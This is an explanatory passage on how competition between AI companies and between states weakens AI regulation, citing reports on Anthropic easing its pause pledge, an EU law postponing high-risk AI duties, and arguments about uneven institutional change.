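Competition discourages AI companies from slowing down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Jones notes that AI laboratories do not fully account for the risks they impose on everyone else, which gives them a reason to move faster than is best for society. Even so, the pauses of August and September show that companies will sometimes stop for weeks while rivals continue.

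Rivalry between states could weaken regulation in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because AI could bring enormous wealth and a decisive military advantage. Training a given AI system also gets cheaper every year, so a lasting ban would require ever wider surveillance. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped weapons from spreading, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

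Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Britain's failed attempts to keep its artisans and machines at home. Those failures show that it is hard to keep a technology from rivals, but they do not show that a country cannot restrict its own use of one. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear power stations after a 1987 referendum, even though neighbouring France already got most of its electricity from nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu could reply that AI would be worth far more to a country than nuclear power was to Italy.

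Governments can relax rules faster than they can build new institutions, because a parliament can change a deadline with one vote but training judges or inspectors takes years. In July 2026, for example, a new European Union law postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

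Nagar and Eaves expect countries' institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few places. A similar divergence occurred in early modern Europe, where costlier wars led cohesive states to build stronger tax systems while divided states such as Poland fell behind. Slow institutional change could therefore hold back growth in many countries but not in the leading ones.

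Competition also puts more pressure on some institutions than on others. Armies and chipmakers have rivals that can defeat them or take their customers. A local planning board has no direct rival, so it may keep its old procedures until a higher authority overrules it or investors build elsewhere.
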